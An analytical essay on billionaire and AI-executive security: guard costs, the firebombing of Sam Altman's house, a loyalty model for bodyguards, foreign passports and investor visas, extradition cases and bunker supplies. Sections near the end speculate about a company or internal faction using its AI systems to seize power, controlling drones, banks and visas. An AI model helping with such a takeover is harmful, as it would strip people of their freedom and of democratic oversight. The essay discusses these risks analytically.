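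Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025, more than four times his salary (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*; Dina, 2026, *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*). The figure became public because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Tesla's spending on Elon Musk's security rose from $2.8 million in 2024 to $4.8 million, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk's $4.8 Million Security Tab Reveals Rising Risks for Billionaire CEOs*. That excludes anything his other companies, such as SpaceX, paid.

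The table sets these amounts beside 2024 figures that Fortune (2025) collected for other technology companies. Zuckerberg's total excludes flights.

| Person protected | Company | Year | Spending on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 2025 | $22.5 million |
| Elon Musk | Tesla | 2025 | $4.8 million |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 2024 | $3.5 million |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 2025 | $2.75 million |
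| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | 2024 | $1.6 million |
| Tim Cook | Apple | 2024 | $1.4 million |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon | 2024 | $1.1 million |

Fame seems to affect security spending more than rank does. Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, received about $1 million of personal security in 2025, plus nearly as much to cover the tax on it, while the finance chief, Susan Li, received about $35,000. Meta explains Zuckerberg's costs by saying that people who dislike the company transfer that feeling to him. Spending does not always rise. Apple had paid $2.4 million for Cook in 2023, and Meta's total for Zuckerberg, including flights, fell from $27.2 million in 2024 to $25.1 million in 2025.

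Large companies outside technology are spending more too. Chen (2026), in *Early Look*, found that 37.8% of the S&P 500 companies that had filed by early April gave executives security perks in 2025, up from 23.6% in 2021. The median value among those companies more than doubled, to about $130,000. Blackstone spent the most in the sample, nearly $13.5 million, but the sample closed nine days before Meta published its figures. Eastman and Broaddus (2026), in *Prevalence of CEO Personal Security Perquisites Continues to Rise*, conclude from company disclosures that the rise was under way before Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was murdered in December 2024, and that it continued at a similar pace afterwards. Many people nonetheless connect the trend with his murder.

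None of this is good evidence that executives expect unrest from mass unemployment. Edison International, a Californian electricity company, is a more telling case. Its reported security costs rose from about $94,000 in 2024 to more than $4.5 million in 2025. Chen links the increase to Thompson's murder and to the wildfires that burned parts of Los Angeles. Edison's experience suggests that security costs can rise quickly after a local disaster, and mass unemployment could raise them at many companies at once.

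Guarding one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time guards. Assuming a guard costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, Amodei's $2.75 million would cover nine guards, enough for two posts. Zuckerberg's $22.5 million would cover 75 guards, enough for about 18 posts divided among several homes. The top tenth of spenders in the S&P 500 pay about $1.2 million per executive, and a Conference Board researcher told Axios that the money probably also goes on armoured vehicles and monitoring (*Spending on CEO security surged over the last year*, 2025). Teams of this size can delay an intruder until the police arrive, but they could not hold off several thousand people for a week.

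Security spending is small compared with what owners could lose in other ways. For example, a 2% annual wealth tax on a $10 billion fortune would cost its owner $200 million a year, about nine times what Meta spent on protecting Zuckerberg.

### Attacks on AI leaders

The best-documented attack on the head of an AI company took place at about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, set an exterior gate alight and fled on foot. Less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about five kilometres away. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The attack injured nobody. *Man charged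 after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) adds that the alleged targets also included a security guard, and that gunfire struck the house a few days later.

Unemployment does not appear to have been the motive for the firebombing. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (CP24, 2026) reports that, according to authorities, Moreno-Gama had written about the danger he believed AI posed to humanity. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) calls him an "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. A gate works equally well against attackers with either motive, but many more people might hold a grievance over unemployment. Few people fear extinction enough to consider violence, whereas unemployment among a quarter of the American workforce would affect about 40 million people. If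 one in a million of them attacked an AI executive, there would be 40 attacks.

The public evidence for 2025 is mostly about threats rather than attacks. Each of Meta's security assessments has identified specific threats to Zuckerberg. In September 2025 Musk wrote on X that he "definitely" needed to "enhance security". Lin reports that threats against AI executives rose sevenfold in 2026. This is alarming, but the rise could be from two threats to 14 or from 200 to 1,400, and most threats are never carried out.

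A security team can easily handle a lone attacker, but Rushkoff told Baxter that owners have to think about everybody who lives nearby. He called successful prepping "a team sport" because, he argued, hungry neighbours will eventually drag the owner out of the bunker. This overstates the danger during high unemployment if shops are still open and the police still respond to calls. It becomes plausible if unrest lasts long enough to stop food deliveries, and the owner then needs guards who will stay and fight.

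### The question in the desert

The five rich men who asked Rushkoff about Alaska and New Zealand were also worried about their guards. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022) describes his meeting in the desert with the men, who came from technology investing and hedge funds and included at least two billionaires. They asked whether a shelter should have its own air supply and how long they should plan to survive without outside help. Then the head of a brokerage firm, who had almost finished building an underground bunker system, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?"

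The men spent the rest of the hour on this question. One had arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound when he gave the signal, but he did not know how he would pay them once even his cryptocurrency was worthless, or what would stop them from choosing their own leader. The group considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and building robots to serve as guards. When Rushkoff told them to treat their guards as friends now, they rolled their eyes.

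A former bodyguard of a billionaire with a bunker told a BBC journalist that in a real emergency the security team's first priority would be to "eliminate" the boss and get into the bunker themselves. The journalist did not think he was joking.

Rushkoff's story deserves more trust than the bodyguard's because he put his name to it and told Baxter much the same story years later. But people who invite a media theorist to the desert to discuss bunkers are probably more anxious than most billionaires. Rushkoff also thinks such men want to escape from everyone else, which gave him a reason to remember the lines that made them look worst.

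The BBC's story comes from one unnamed man predicting what his former colleagues would do in a situation none of them had faced. He might have been boasting or have disliked his employer. A team seriously planning a murder would also be unwise to discuss it with people who talk to journalists. JC Cole, a former president of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia who witnessed the Soviet collapse, wrote to Rushkoff to agree that the wealthy would have trouble with their security teams. His experience is relevant, but he was selling an alternative, a $3 million stake in a network of guarded farms.

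These anecdotes are reasonable evidence that owners and guards have thought about betrayal. They cannot tell us how likely it is.

### When is loyalty worth more than the refuge?

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let w be a guard's yearly pay, and let δ (delta) be the value today of a dollar that the guard expects next year. If δ is 0.95, the guard counts next year's dollar as 95 cents, partly from impatience and partly because the job might end. All the guard's present and future pay is then worth

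w + δw + δ²w + … = w / (1 − δ)

The guard stays loyal while this is more than V, the value of seizing the refuge:

w / (1 − δ) > V

With pay of $300,000 a year and a δ of 0.95, the left-hand side is $300,000 / 0.05, or $6 million.

In ordinary times V is well below this. If a guard could carry off $5 million in gold, had a 10% chance of getting away with it, and regarded prison as equivalent to losing $10 million, V would be 0.1 × $5 million − 0.9 × $10 million, or minus $8.5 million. The guard would have no reason to steal even if the job paid nothing. If the police and courts stopped working, however, V would rise to $5 million, and the guard would stay honest only for a salary above $250,000.

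A breakdown of society would reduce the value of loyalty at the same time. The table shows how much, for a guard on $300,000.

| What the guard expects | Yearly pay at today's prices | δ | Value of staying loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal life continues | $300,000 | 0.95 | $6 million |
| Each year, even odds that the job survives | $300,000 | 0.475 | $571,000 |
| Money loses 90% of its buying power | $30,000 | 0.95 | $600,000 |
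| Both of these | $30,000 | 0.475 | $57,000 |
| Money buys nothing | $0 | 0.95 | $0 |

Doubling the salary would double every amount in the last column, but the bottom amount would still be zero. A bonus paid in advance does not help either, because a guard who changes sides keeps it. A bonus payable later needs a court to enforce it, or at least an employer whose money still has value. V has also risen, because a working well and a year's food may now be the most valuable things in the area.

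The employer could pay in food and shelter instead of money. This helps less than one might expect, since guards who took over the refuge would have the food and shelter anyway. Let b be the yearly value of a guard's board, let e be the extra that each guard would gain every year from taking the employer's share, and let K be the cost of the takeover, including the risk of being shot and any feelings of guilt. The guards stay loyal if

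b / (1 − δ) > (b + e) / (1 − δ) − K

The terms in b cancel, which leaves K > e / (1 − δ). The threat of expulsion may still deter a single guard, but generous rations do not deter all the guards from taking over together. To prevent that, the employer has to make a takeover harder or leave less to take.

Guards could gain a lot of food by taking the owners' share. If 12 guards and a family of four have enough food for a year, the guards alone could live on it for 16 months.

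Mass unemployment is a different case, because money and courts would probably keep working. Unemployment might even make guards more loyal. A guard who could earn $100,000 elsewhere loses $200,000 a year by getting fired, which is worth $4 million in the model. If AI has destroyed the other jobs, the guard loses the full $300,000 a year, or $6 million. Economists have long argued that unemployment disciplines workers in this way. But guards might be less loyal if they have relatives in the crowd outside, or if they expect AI to replace them. In the model, a guard who expects only two more years of pay values the job at $585,000 instead of $6 million.

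The model treats each guard as deciding alone, but seizing a refuge from an armed team takes several people, and anyone who proposes it risks being exposed by a colleague. The winners would then have the same problem the employer had, because they would need to agree on a leader and trust one another. These difficulties lower V. The model also ignores that many guards follow a professional code or like the people they protect. Some soldiers have kept obeying orders after their pay stopped, and others have mutinied while still being paid. The inequality is more useful for showing whether a change makes betrayal more or less likely than for predicting what a particular guard would do.

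### Friends, families, shares and robots

Rushkoff advises treating guards well. Affection has a big advantage over a salary because it does not depend on a bank. In the model, it raises K, because betraying a friend hurts. It also costs little. But the employer has to start years in advance and be sincere, since guards spend all day watching how he behaves. Even real friendship may not keep guards loyal when their own children are hungry somewhere else.

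Guards would have more reason to come and stay if they could bring their families. A guard with a spouse and children in a distant city has a strong reason to leave, or never to come. The dozen Navy SEALs who were supposed to arrive on a signal would get it just when their own families needed them. A guard whose children are inside also has more to lose from a gunfight there. The drawback is that families need food. Supplies that would last ten people five years would last 12 guards and the owner's family of four about three years. If each guard also brought a partner and two children, the same supplies would have to feed 52 people and would run out in under a year.

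Locks and collars, which the men in the desert preferred, look worse than either. If only the owner knows the combination to the food store, the guards have a reason to keep him alive but not to keep him free, and everyone could starve if he died of an illness. The guards would therefore want to break the lock early. Collars would require armed professionals to agree to wear them, and would give the guards a grievance and a reason to seize the switch.

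Sharing the refuge protects the owner by reducing what the guards would gain from a takeover. Suppose the owner keeps half of everything and 12 guards divide the rest, so that each has about 4%. If they removed the owner, each would have about 8%. If the owner and the guards hold 13 equal shares instead, a takeover raises each guard's share only from 7.7% to 8.3%, which hardly justifies the violence. The shares have to consist of keys, votes and knowledge of how the refuge works, since no court will enforce a certificate. An owner who agrees to this gives up most of his authority, which is what the guards had a reason to take from him.

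Cole extended the idea to people outside the fence. He planned to train young farmers, recruit a doctor and a dentist for each farm, and use his farms as models for locally owned ones elsewhere, so that fewer people would go hungry. He had guns and guard dogs, but he told Rushkoff that gangs worried him less than "the woman at the end of the driveway holding a baby". By 2022 he had not persuaded anyone to invest. That fits with the eye-rolling in the desert, but one failed sales effort is weak evidence about what billionaires want.

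Robots may appeal to an owner who doesn't want to share supplies with human guards, because they don't eat and have no families to protect. But robots need spare parts, electricity and software repairs, so someone must be able to open them up and change what they do, and the owner has to trust that person. Two engineers are easier to feed and befriend than a dozen soldiers, but an engineer with the passwords may be able to seize the refuge alone, while a guard would need allies. The owner could learn to do the maintenance, though few billionaires have the time or skill. Remote support from the manufacturer would work only if the manufacturer and the internet survived. If the danger outside were a hostile AI, the armed robots could also become a danger to the people inside, because they run on software.

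## Would a foreign home protect owners from a seizure of power?

Walls and guards are little use against a government that controls the army, so an owner who fears a seizure of power at home may plan to leave the country. An owner living abroad is away from the new rulers' police but subject to another government, which decides who may enter, stay and buy land, what tax they pay, and whom to hand over to other countries. The plan works only while that government is willing and able to protect a rich foreigner.

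Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, is the best case to study, because official documents and court rulings describe much of what he has arranged.

### Thiel's passports and land

New Zealand made Thiel a citizen in June 2011, although he had spent only 12 days there, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2017). Applicants normally need to spend more than 1,300 days in the country over five years. Officials at first withheld the 12-day figure to protect his privacy. The Ombudsman's *Request for the number of days Peter Thiel spent in New Zealand* explains that they had to release it because his privacy interest was low and the public interest was high.

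AP's *Peter Thiel became New Zealand citizen in California in 2011* is based on 145 pages of government documents. Thiel wrote in his application that he would keep living in the United States, but that he had found "no other country that aligns more with my view of the future". Officials cited his investment in the accounting software company Xero and his NZ$1 million donation after the Christchurch earthquake. He made the donation ten weeks before the approval, according to an RNZ timeline (2017). The minister approved the application under a special power that ministers used for only 92 of about 150,000 applications over five years. Thiel took the oath at a consulate in California, and the public did not learn of his citizenship until 2017.

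Citizenship made it easier for Thiel to buy land, but he still needed permission to build on it. In 2015 he paid NZ$13.5 million for 193 hectares at Damper Bay, near the lakeside town of Wānaka. As a citizen, he did not need the approval that foreign buyers must get, the NZ Herald reported. His company applied to build a grass-roofed lodge for up to 30 guests, but a council panel refused permission in 2022. The Environment Court rejected his appeal, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Lodge's fate sealed as Thiel appeal fails*. The judge found that the planned trees would not hide the buildings from several public viewpoints, and the company did not appeal further, RNZ (2024) reported. A local opponent said in RNZ's *Reports Peter Thiel has abandoned plans for luxury Wānaka lodge 'speculation'* (2024) that the company had not withdrawn its application.

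Thiel lost in court even though the district council had stopped resisting and said it neither supported nor opposed the lodge (QLDC, 2024). The court later ordered the council to pay NZ$44,199 in costs. A wealthy neighbour paid for much of the opposition. A lodge for 30 guests is an odd design for a hiding place, so the dispute is weak evidence that Thiel was building a refuge. It is better evidence that New Zealand's courts do not defer to billionaires. Their independence worked against Thiel in this case, but he would want it if a foreign government asked for his arrest.

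Thiel applied for a Maltese passport in 2022 and has recently bought land in Uruguay, according to *Why is Peter Thiel in Argentina?* (Bawa, 2026), which cites *The New York Times* for the Maltese application. The documents from 2011 show that he was still a German citizen, which already entitled him to live anywhere in the European Union, so a Maltese passport would mostly have been a backup. In April 2026 he met Argentina's president, Javier Milei. *Hackeando Peter Thiel na Argentina* (González and Leclercq, 2026) treats the meeting as the formal announcement that he had moved there with his family. His house in Buenos Aires cost US$12 million.

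### Why Argentina, and is he there?

Journalists have proposed tax, fear of disaster and politics as Thiel's motives. Tax is a weak explanation. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, as Osmonbekov points out in *The global rich like Peter Thiel are eyeing the exit door* (2026), so a house in Buenos Aires does not reduce Thiel's federal bill. Campaigners in California have proposed a 5% tax on billionaires' assets, or $1.5 billion on a fortune of $30 billion. That is a good reason to leave California, but Bawa notes that Thiel could do so by moving to Miami, where he already owns property.

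*The New York Times* called Argentina one of Thiel's "back-up countries" and suggested that it might also be an escape from nuclear war or runaway AI, two dangers he has warned about in public. Thiel has not confirmed the reporters' inference. Bawa thinks it more likely that Thiel, who enjoys unusual political experiments, has found a president who shares his ambitions. That may well explain Buenos Aires, but not the land in Uruguay or the Maltese application. Someone who seeks the right to live in several countries probably values having somewhere to go, whatever else attracts him to each one.

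Thiel may not spend much time in Argentina. Reporters from the magazine *Noticias* watched his house on several days in June 2026 and described what they found in the Buenos Aires Times' *Peter Thiel's broken doorbell* (2026). Fallen leaves covered the entrance and a parked truck, nobody answered the bell, and a doorman said the owner was not home. Neighbours had heard that he was already leaving, though the family had supposedly moved in only two months earlier. A few days of watching cannot establish where he lives, and the doorman had reasons to be discreet.

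An owner doesn't need to live abroad before using an exit plan, but does need a right to enter the country, and secrecy would help. Thiel has little secrecy left in Buenos Aires, since a magazine named his street and the bus that stops nearby. Jucan reported in *Mutarea unui celebru miliardar tech în America de Sud* (2026) that dozens of protesters gathered outside the house in early September.

### What New Zealand offers newcomers

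Few people could now repeat what Thiel did in 2011. The rich normally use the Active Investor Plus visa, which New Zealand made much cheaper in April 2025. Immigration New Zealand's *2025 changes to the Active Investor Plus Visa and statistics post-change* gives the figures up to 25 September 2026.

| | Growth category | Balanced category |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum investment | NZ$5 million for 3 years | NZ$10 million for 5 years |
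| Time required in the country | 21 days in total | Usually 105 days in total |
| Applications | 813 | 136 |
| Approved | 417 | 79 |

Americans made 305 of the 949 applications, and those 305 covered 924 people. Applications rose from about four a month under the old rules to more than 50. Fear of trouble in the United States may have contributed, but New Zealand had also cut the minimum investment from NZ$15 million and dropped the English test, so the rise alone is weak evidence of applicants' motives.

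The visa lets its holder stay indefinitely, with conditions. Border officers can refuse entry to a holder whose circumstances have changed since getting it, and an investor who has not met the conditions by the end of the investment period may have to leave, according to Immigration New Zealand's *Active Investor Plus Visa*. Most applicants wait up to ten and a half weeks for approval in principle and then have to move their money to New Zealand, which would be difficult if a new regime at home had frozen it.

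New Zealand officials can now refuse residence to an applicant who poses an "unacceptable risk" to the immigration system, even if the applicant passes the usual character checks. The rule is aimed at people facing international sanctions or serious criminal charges, according to News Wire's *Golden visa rules tightened as New Zealand investor visa changes take effect* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting. A government that had seized power could easily bring serious charges against its rich opponents, so the rule could hurt the people who most need to escape. Officials might conclude that the charges were false, but they might have to do so while that government was threatening New Zealand's exports. They have not reviewed earlier approvals, so an owner who already has residence is safer from this rule than one who waits to apply.

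Since 6 March 2026, holders of New Zealand investor visas have been able to buy or build a house worth at least NZ$5 million. They still need official consent, which should usually take about five working days, according to *Investor visa holders will soon be able to buy a home* (2025), a guide from the government's land agency, LINZ. Bell Gully's *Overseas Investment Act update*, published by the law firm, explains that this exception does not cover farms or other sensitive land. An American investor with one of these visas can therefore use the exception to buy a mansion in Auckland, but would need a separate consent to buy a remote farm with its own water.

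So far, few visa holders have used it. By October, they had bought 32 of the 174 homes sold for more than NZ$5 million since March, according to New Zealand Sotheby's International Realty's *Election 2026* (2026). The estate agency wants a lower threshold in some regions, so it has a reason to make the current figure sound disappointing. Still, with 32 purchases against 496 approvals, most investors do not seem to have hurried to buy an expensive house.

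The government can also change the rules. According to LINZ, owning sensitive New Zealand assets is still a "privilege" for overseas persons under the amended law. After the election on 7 November 2026, four parties began coalition talks, and their agreement will decide whether the visa survives in its present form. One of them, New Zealand First, had campaigned to raise the wait for citizenship from five years to at least ten (*NZ First Announces Immigration Reform Policies*, 2026). Citizenship is more secure than a visa. When New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners in 2020, it still admitted citizens.

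### Argentina's unopened scheme

Argentina plans to sell citizenship, the more secure status. A 2025 decree offered it to foreigners who make a "relevant investment", regardless of how long they have lived there, and a later decree created an agency to assess applicants. The migration authority would have 30 business days to decide after background and security checks, according to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*, a United Nations publication. The government has not set the price. Osmonbekov cites a *Financial Times* report that it may be a donation of about $500,000 or the purchase of $1 million in government bonds.

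Argentina's citizenship-by-investment scheme has mostly met with delays. The economy ministry sought a contractor to design and promote it for four years or until the agency had recommended 5,000 applicants, whichever came first (Ministerio de Economía, 2026). The ministry cancelled that tender on 14 April 2026, according to the lawyer Carello in *Ciudadanía por Inversión* (2026). Later that month, Milei appointed an unpaid director for the agency (Boletín Oficial, *Decreto 285/2026*, 2026). A court decision in June then put the scheme's legal basis in doubt, according to Sable International, a firm that advises on such schemes. A consultant at Henley & Partners told Osmonbekov that the firm expected a launch by the end of the year, but Henley has clients waiting and earns money when they apply.

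The older route to Argentine citizenship, through residence, is slower and safer. The constitution, as quoted in the Boletín Oficial, the state gazette, lets foreigners buy land and allows them to become citizens after two continuous years of residence. It also exempts them from extraordinary forced contributions, which should appeal to a billionaire worried about confiscation. Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls residence the only reliable and "legally uncontested" path for foreign investors. Thiel would need to be in the country, so long absences could be a problem. Officials can shorten the two years for people who have served the republic. A friendly president would help with that, but Milei's current term ends in December 2027.

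In *Private Wealth 2026*, Tula and Robinson (2026) say it is also an open question whether citizenship by investment would by itself make someone an Argentine tax resident. If it did, an owner might owe tax there every year, even without using the house.

### If only one country falls

A foreign home is most likely to protect its owner from a regime with little power outside its own territory, as the break-up of the Russian oil company Yukos shows. In July 2003 Russian police arrested Platon Lebedev, one of the company's main shareholders. His partner Leonid Nevzlin moved to Israel that year and became a citizen. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of Yukos and then Russia's richest man, stayed in Russia. Armed officers arrested him that October when his plane stopped in Siberia, and he spent ten years in prison.

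A Russian court sentenced Nevzlin to life in prison in his absence in 2008, for organising murders that he denies having any part in. Israel refused to extradite him, and he stayed free. The same prosecutors pursued both men over the affairs of the same company, which makes their cases an unusually close comparison between leaving and staying.

The owners' distance from Russia did not save Yukos. The state broke up the company, and most of it went to the state oil firm Rosneft. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded the former majority shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia contested for more than a decade. A foreign home protects a person's physical safety much better than it protects a fortune left behind. Thiel's purchases at Damper Bay and in Buenos Aires together cost roughly US$20 million, less than a thousandth of his wealth. David Lesperance, a tax and immigration adviser,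 told Osmonbekov that clients should decide separately where to live and where to keep their assets. That is sensible, but a founder whose fortune is mostly shares in one American company cannot move it without selling them.

Owners would also have to judge when to leave. Khodorkovsky had almost four months after Lebedev's arrest to decide. An owner who waits for certainty may find the airport closed, but leaving at every alarm would mean spending years abroad for nothing. AI could shorten the warning, because a regime with automated surveillance could notice that a billionaire had moved money, sent the children ahead and asked a pilot to be ready, and stop the plane before it left.

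### If the state can reach abroad

An American owner may be wrong to expect a seizure of power to affect only one country. Whoever took power in Washington would inherit the world's largest military budget, intelligence services that work closely with New Zealand's, and great influence over dollar payments. They would also inherit extradition treaties, under which one country hands over people whom another wants to put on trial. The United States has these treaties with New Zealand, Argentina, Uruguay and Malta, which include every country on Thiel's list of newer options. Such treaties usually exclude political offences, but a regime can charge an opponent with fraud instead.

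New Zealand has already arrested a rich investor at the request of the United States. Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, was granted residence in 2010 under an earlier investor category. In January 2012 police arrived by helicopter at his mansion near Auckland and found him in its safe room. American prosecutors had charged him with copyright offences, racketeering and money laundering, all of which he denies. He spent a month in custody, and the courts froze much of his property. The prime minister later apologised because a New Zealand intelligence agency had unlawfully spied on Dotcom, whose residence should have protected him.

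But the justice minister did not sign an extradition order until August 2024, more than twelve years after the raid. Dotcom had meanwhile appealed as far as the Supreme Court. The case concerned ordinary criminal charges brought by a democracy, and New Zealand might resist a dictatorship harder, or give in sooner under threats. Still, the case suggests that owners with a refuge in a country with independent courts can delay extradition for years, which could be long enough to outlast a short-lived regime.

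The same courts enforce other people's claims on an owner's property. OneRoof reports that Roger Ver, an early bitcoin investor, lent $15 million for the purchase of Dotcom's later home near Queenstown, and that Dotcom lost a High Court case that required him to register Ver's mortgage. Legal title protects an owner only as far as the host country's courts will enforce it, and buying a house through loans and companies gives other people more ways to claim it.

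Governments can also freeze assets without arresting anyone. The Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich held Israeli and Portuguese passports when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within weeks Britain and the European Union had sanctioned him, even though Portugal is an EU member. He had to sell Chelsea football club, and the £2.5 billion went into a frozen account. A court on the low-tax island of Jersey froze more than $7 billion in assets that officials suspected were connected to him. His two largest yachts stayed out of reach because they sailed to Turkey, which had not joined the sanctions.

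Collecting passports helps if one host country changes its visa rules, but hardly at all if the regime at home can force every host to cooperate. In an invented example, each of three host countries has a 70% chance of protecting an exile, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If there is also a 50% chance that the regime can force all of them to cooperate, the exile's chance falls to 0.5 × 0.97, or about 49%, and a fourth passport raises it only to just under 50%. A country on bad terms with the regime would be a better choice, though it may be an unpleasant place for a foreign billionaire to depend on.

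AI would probably let states pursue exiles abroad with fewer people. Watching one exile around the clock now takes a team, so even large states concentrate on a few. If software could follow thousands of exiles through flight records, bank transfers and satellite images, a regime would have less reason to leave the less prominent ones alone.

### A bunker for the people who build AGI

Ilya Sutskever proposed a company bunker because of a related danger, that governments would want to take AGI for themselves. In the summer of 2023 Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was explaining a plan to new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". When one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant, he replied, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to Karen Hao's account in *The Atlantic*, which Slashdot quotes. He said the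 scientists who made AGI would need protection because governments everywhere would intensely desire such a powerful technology, and he added that entering the bunker would be optional.

Hao's source for the conversation was a researcher in the room, and her book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees. OpenAI and Sutskever did not respond to requests for comment for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025). The same researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture", so he may have meant the bunker literally. Hao does not give hiding from the AI as his reason for wanting one, though many retellings imply it.

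A bunker would offer the scientists some protection from foreign agents who wanted to kidnap or kill them, provided the government outside was friendly. An ordinary guarded building would offer most of the same protection. A bunker would do very little against the scientists' own government, which would know where to find everyone it wanted and could cut the power, block the road and wait.

The scientists are only part of what a government would want. A trained AI system is a very large file of numbers, which runs on thousands of chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Soldiers could take over the data centres and copy the file while its makers were safe underground. The scientists' knowledge would still be useful, especially if the system needed further work, so keeping them out of reach might delay a new owner but would not prevent the seizure.

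### If an AI company takes power

A company that tried to seize power would start without police, border controls or extradition treaties. It might gain them by taking over a government, for example if its systems ran the army's drones and its managers could decide whose orders the drones followed. An owner who had fled abroad would then face much the same danger as an exile from any other regime with as much power abroad.

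If the company acted alone, its reach would depend on who used its software. A rival founder might flee to a lakeside house in New Zealand, only to find that the bank, the phone network and the immigration ministry all run on the company's AI. The company could then lock his accounts, read his messages and perhaps cancel his visa without sending anybody to the house. Being far from California would not protect him. A well with a hand pump, some cash and a neighbour willing to take it would help him more than another passport, at least until the company could hire or build a force to send after him.

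The host country might depend too heavily on the company to refuse its demands. A government can defy a foreign president and still collect taxes, but one that needs a company's systems to pay pensions and run hospitals may hand over an unpopular billionaire fairly quickly. An exile would be safer in a country that could switch to other suppliers or that had its own data centres and engineers.

For insiders at AI companies, the people taking power may be their colleagues. A chief executive with a house in Argentina could flee from a faction of managers that controlled the company's most powerful AI system, if he noticed in time. Scientists who had gone into a company bunker might be unable to escape, because the faction could be inside with them or control the door.

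## How long could a refuge last if infrastructure collapsed?

A hand pump and some cash would help an owner through the first days of an infrastructure collapse, when mains power, phones and card payments stop. People in any well-stocked house can manage for a week. A collapse lasting years would be much harder, and a cyberattack might cause one if it wrecked large transformers and other equipment faster than factories could replace them. The refuge would then have to provide its own air, water, food, power, cooling, medicine and spare parts, and people would have to leave once any essential supply ran out.

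Survival Condo, a converted missile silo in Kansas, is the best public example of a stocked shelter because the company describes its equipment to sell flats. Its owner, Larry Hall, bought the silo in 2008 and built a 15-storey underground tower inside it. In *Providing the Ultimate Off-Grid Living Solution*, the company promises support for 36 to 75 people for more than five years. Bradley Garrett, who spent three years studying people who prepare for disaster, toured the building in 2018 and reported Hall's explanations in The Conversation. Nobody has tested the claims with 75 people sealed inside, but the figures are detailed enough to check against one another. Supporting 75 people for five years amounts to 375 person-years.

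### Air, water and food for 75 people

Three military-grade filters remove fallout, germs and chemicals from the incoming air, and each can handle 2,000 cubic feet a minute. One filter would give 75 people about 27 cubic feet a minute each, which is more than a typical office gets, so the other two are spares. But the filters only clean outside air, so if smoke or gas forced the occupants to close the intakes, they could breathe only the air already inside.

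If the silo were sealed and had no equipment to absorb carbon dioxide, breathable air would run out first. With nine-foot ceilings, its 54,000 square feet would hold about 14,000 cubic metres of air. Seventy-five people breathe out roughly 37 cubic metres of carbon dioxide a day, which would raise its concentration by about 0.27 percentage points. It would reach 3%, enough to cause headaches and breathlessness, in about 11 days, well before the occupants ran short of oxygen.

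According to Survival Condo's *Experience Unmatched Safety, Comfort & Luxury*, the water tanks hold 75,000 gallons, or 1,000 gallons a person. That would last 250 days at four gallons (15 litres) a person a day, roughly the minimum that aid agencies use in emergencies. It would last less than two weeks at the 80 gallons a day that an average American uses at home. The 50,000-gallon swimming pool could add five months at the emergency rate. Over five years, the group would need about 550,000 gallons at that rate, so most of the water would have to come from outside the tanks. The treatment system can clean 10,000 gallons a day, far more than enough, as long as the pumps have power.

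The food supply is smaller than the advertising suggests. Each flat comes with "a five-year supply" per person, but the company also states that a full-floor flat holds 30 person-years of food and a half-floor flat 15. That would last five years for six people in a full-floor flat or three in a half-floor flat, but the flats can house ten and five people respectively, who would finish the food in three years. If the building's lower figure of 36 people assumes the smaller households, the flats hold 180 person-years of food in total, which 75 people would eat in 2.4 years.

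To stay for five years at 2,200 kilocalories a day, 75 people would need about 300 million kilocalories, or 75 tonnes of dried food. They would have about 36 tonnes, enough for 180 person-years. Owners could buy the rest, and the silo's communal grocery store may hold some of it. The 36 tonnes alone would last longer per person than the supplies in the bunker that the US government built for Congress under the Greenbrier resort in West Virginia. According to Popular Science's *This Bomb Shelter is Part of the World's First Underground Luxury Community*, that bunker could supply all of Congress and 600 staff for 45 days, or about 140 person-years.

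Hall told NPR (2017) that the silo also had hydroponic gardens and fish tanks, and that with these and its wind turbine "we could be off grid indefinitely". The electricity supply makes this implausible. A daily diet of 2,200 kilocalories contains about 2.6 kilowatt-hours. If indoor crops turn 1% of the electricity for their lamps into edible calories, a reasonable rough figure, each person's diet would need 11 kilowatts around the clock. Seventy-five people would need about 800 kilowatts, but Hall told Garrett that the whole building ran on 50 to 60. The gardens could provide salad and some vitamins. Rushkoff adds that sealed gardens are brittle because people in a bunker cannot replace a contaminated crop or a bad batch of soil, as growers on the surface can.

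### Power, heat and things that break

The company lists the local grid, a wind turbine and a diesel generator as the building's sources of electricity. An infrastructure collapse would remove the grid. Hall told Garrett that he expects ice and hail to destroy the turbine within five years, though a year earlier he had told NPR that the building could run indefinitely. The building also has 386 submarine batteries, but these only store power, so the occupants would depend on diesel for most of a long stay.

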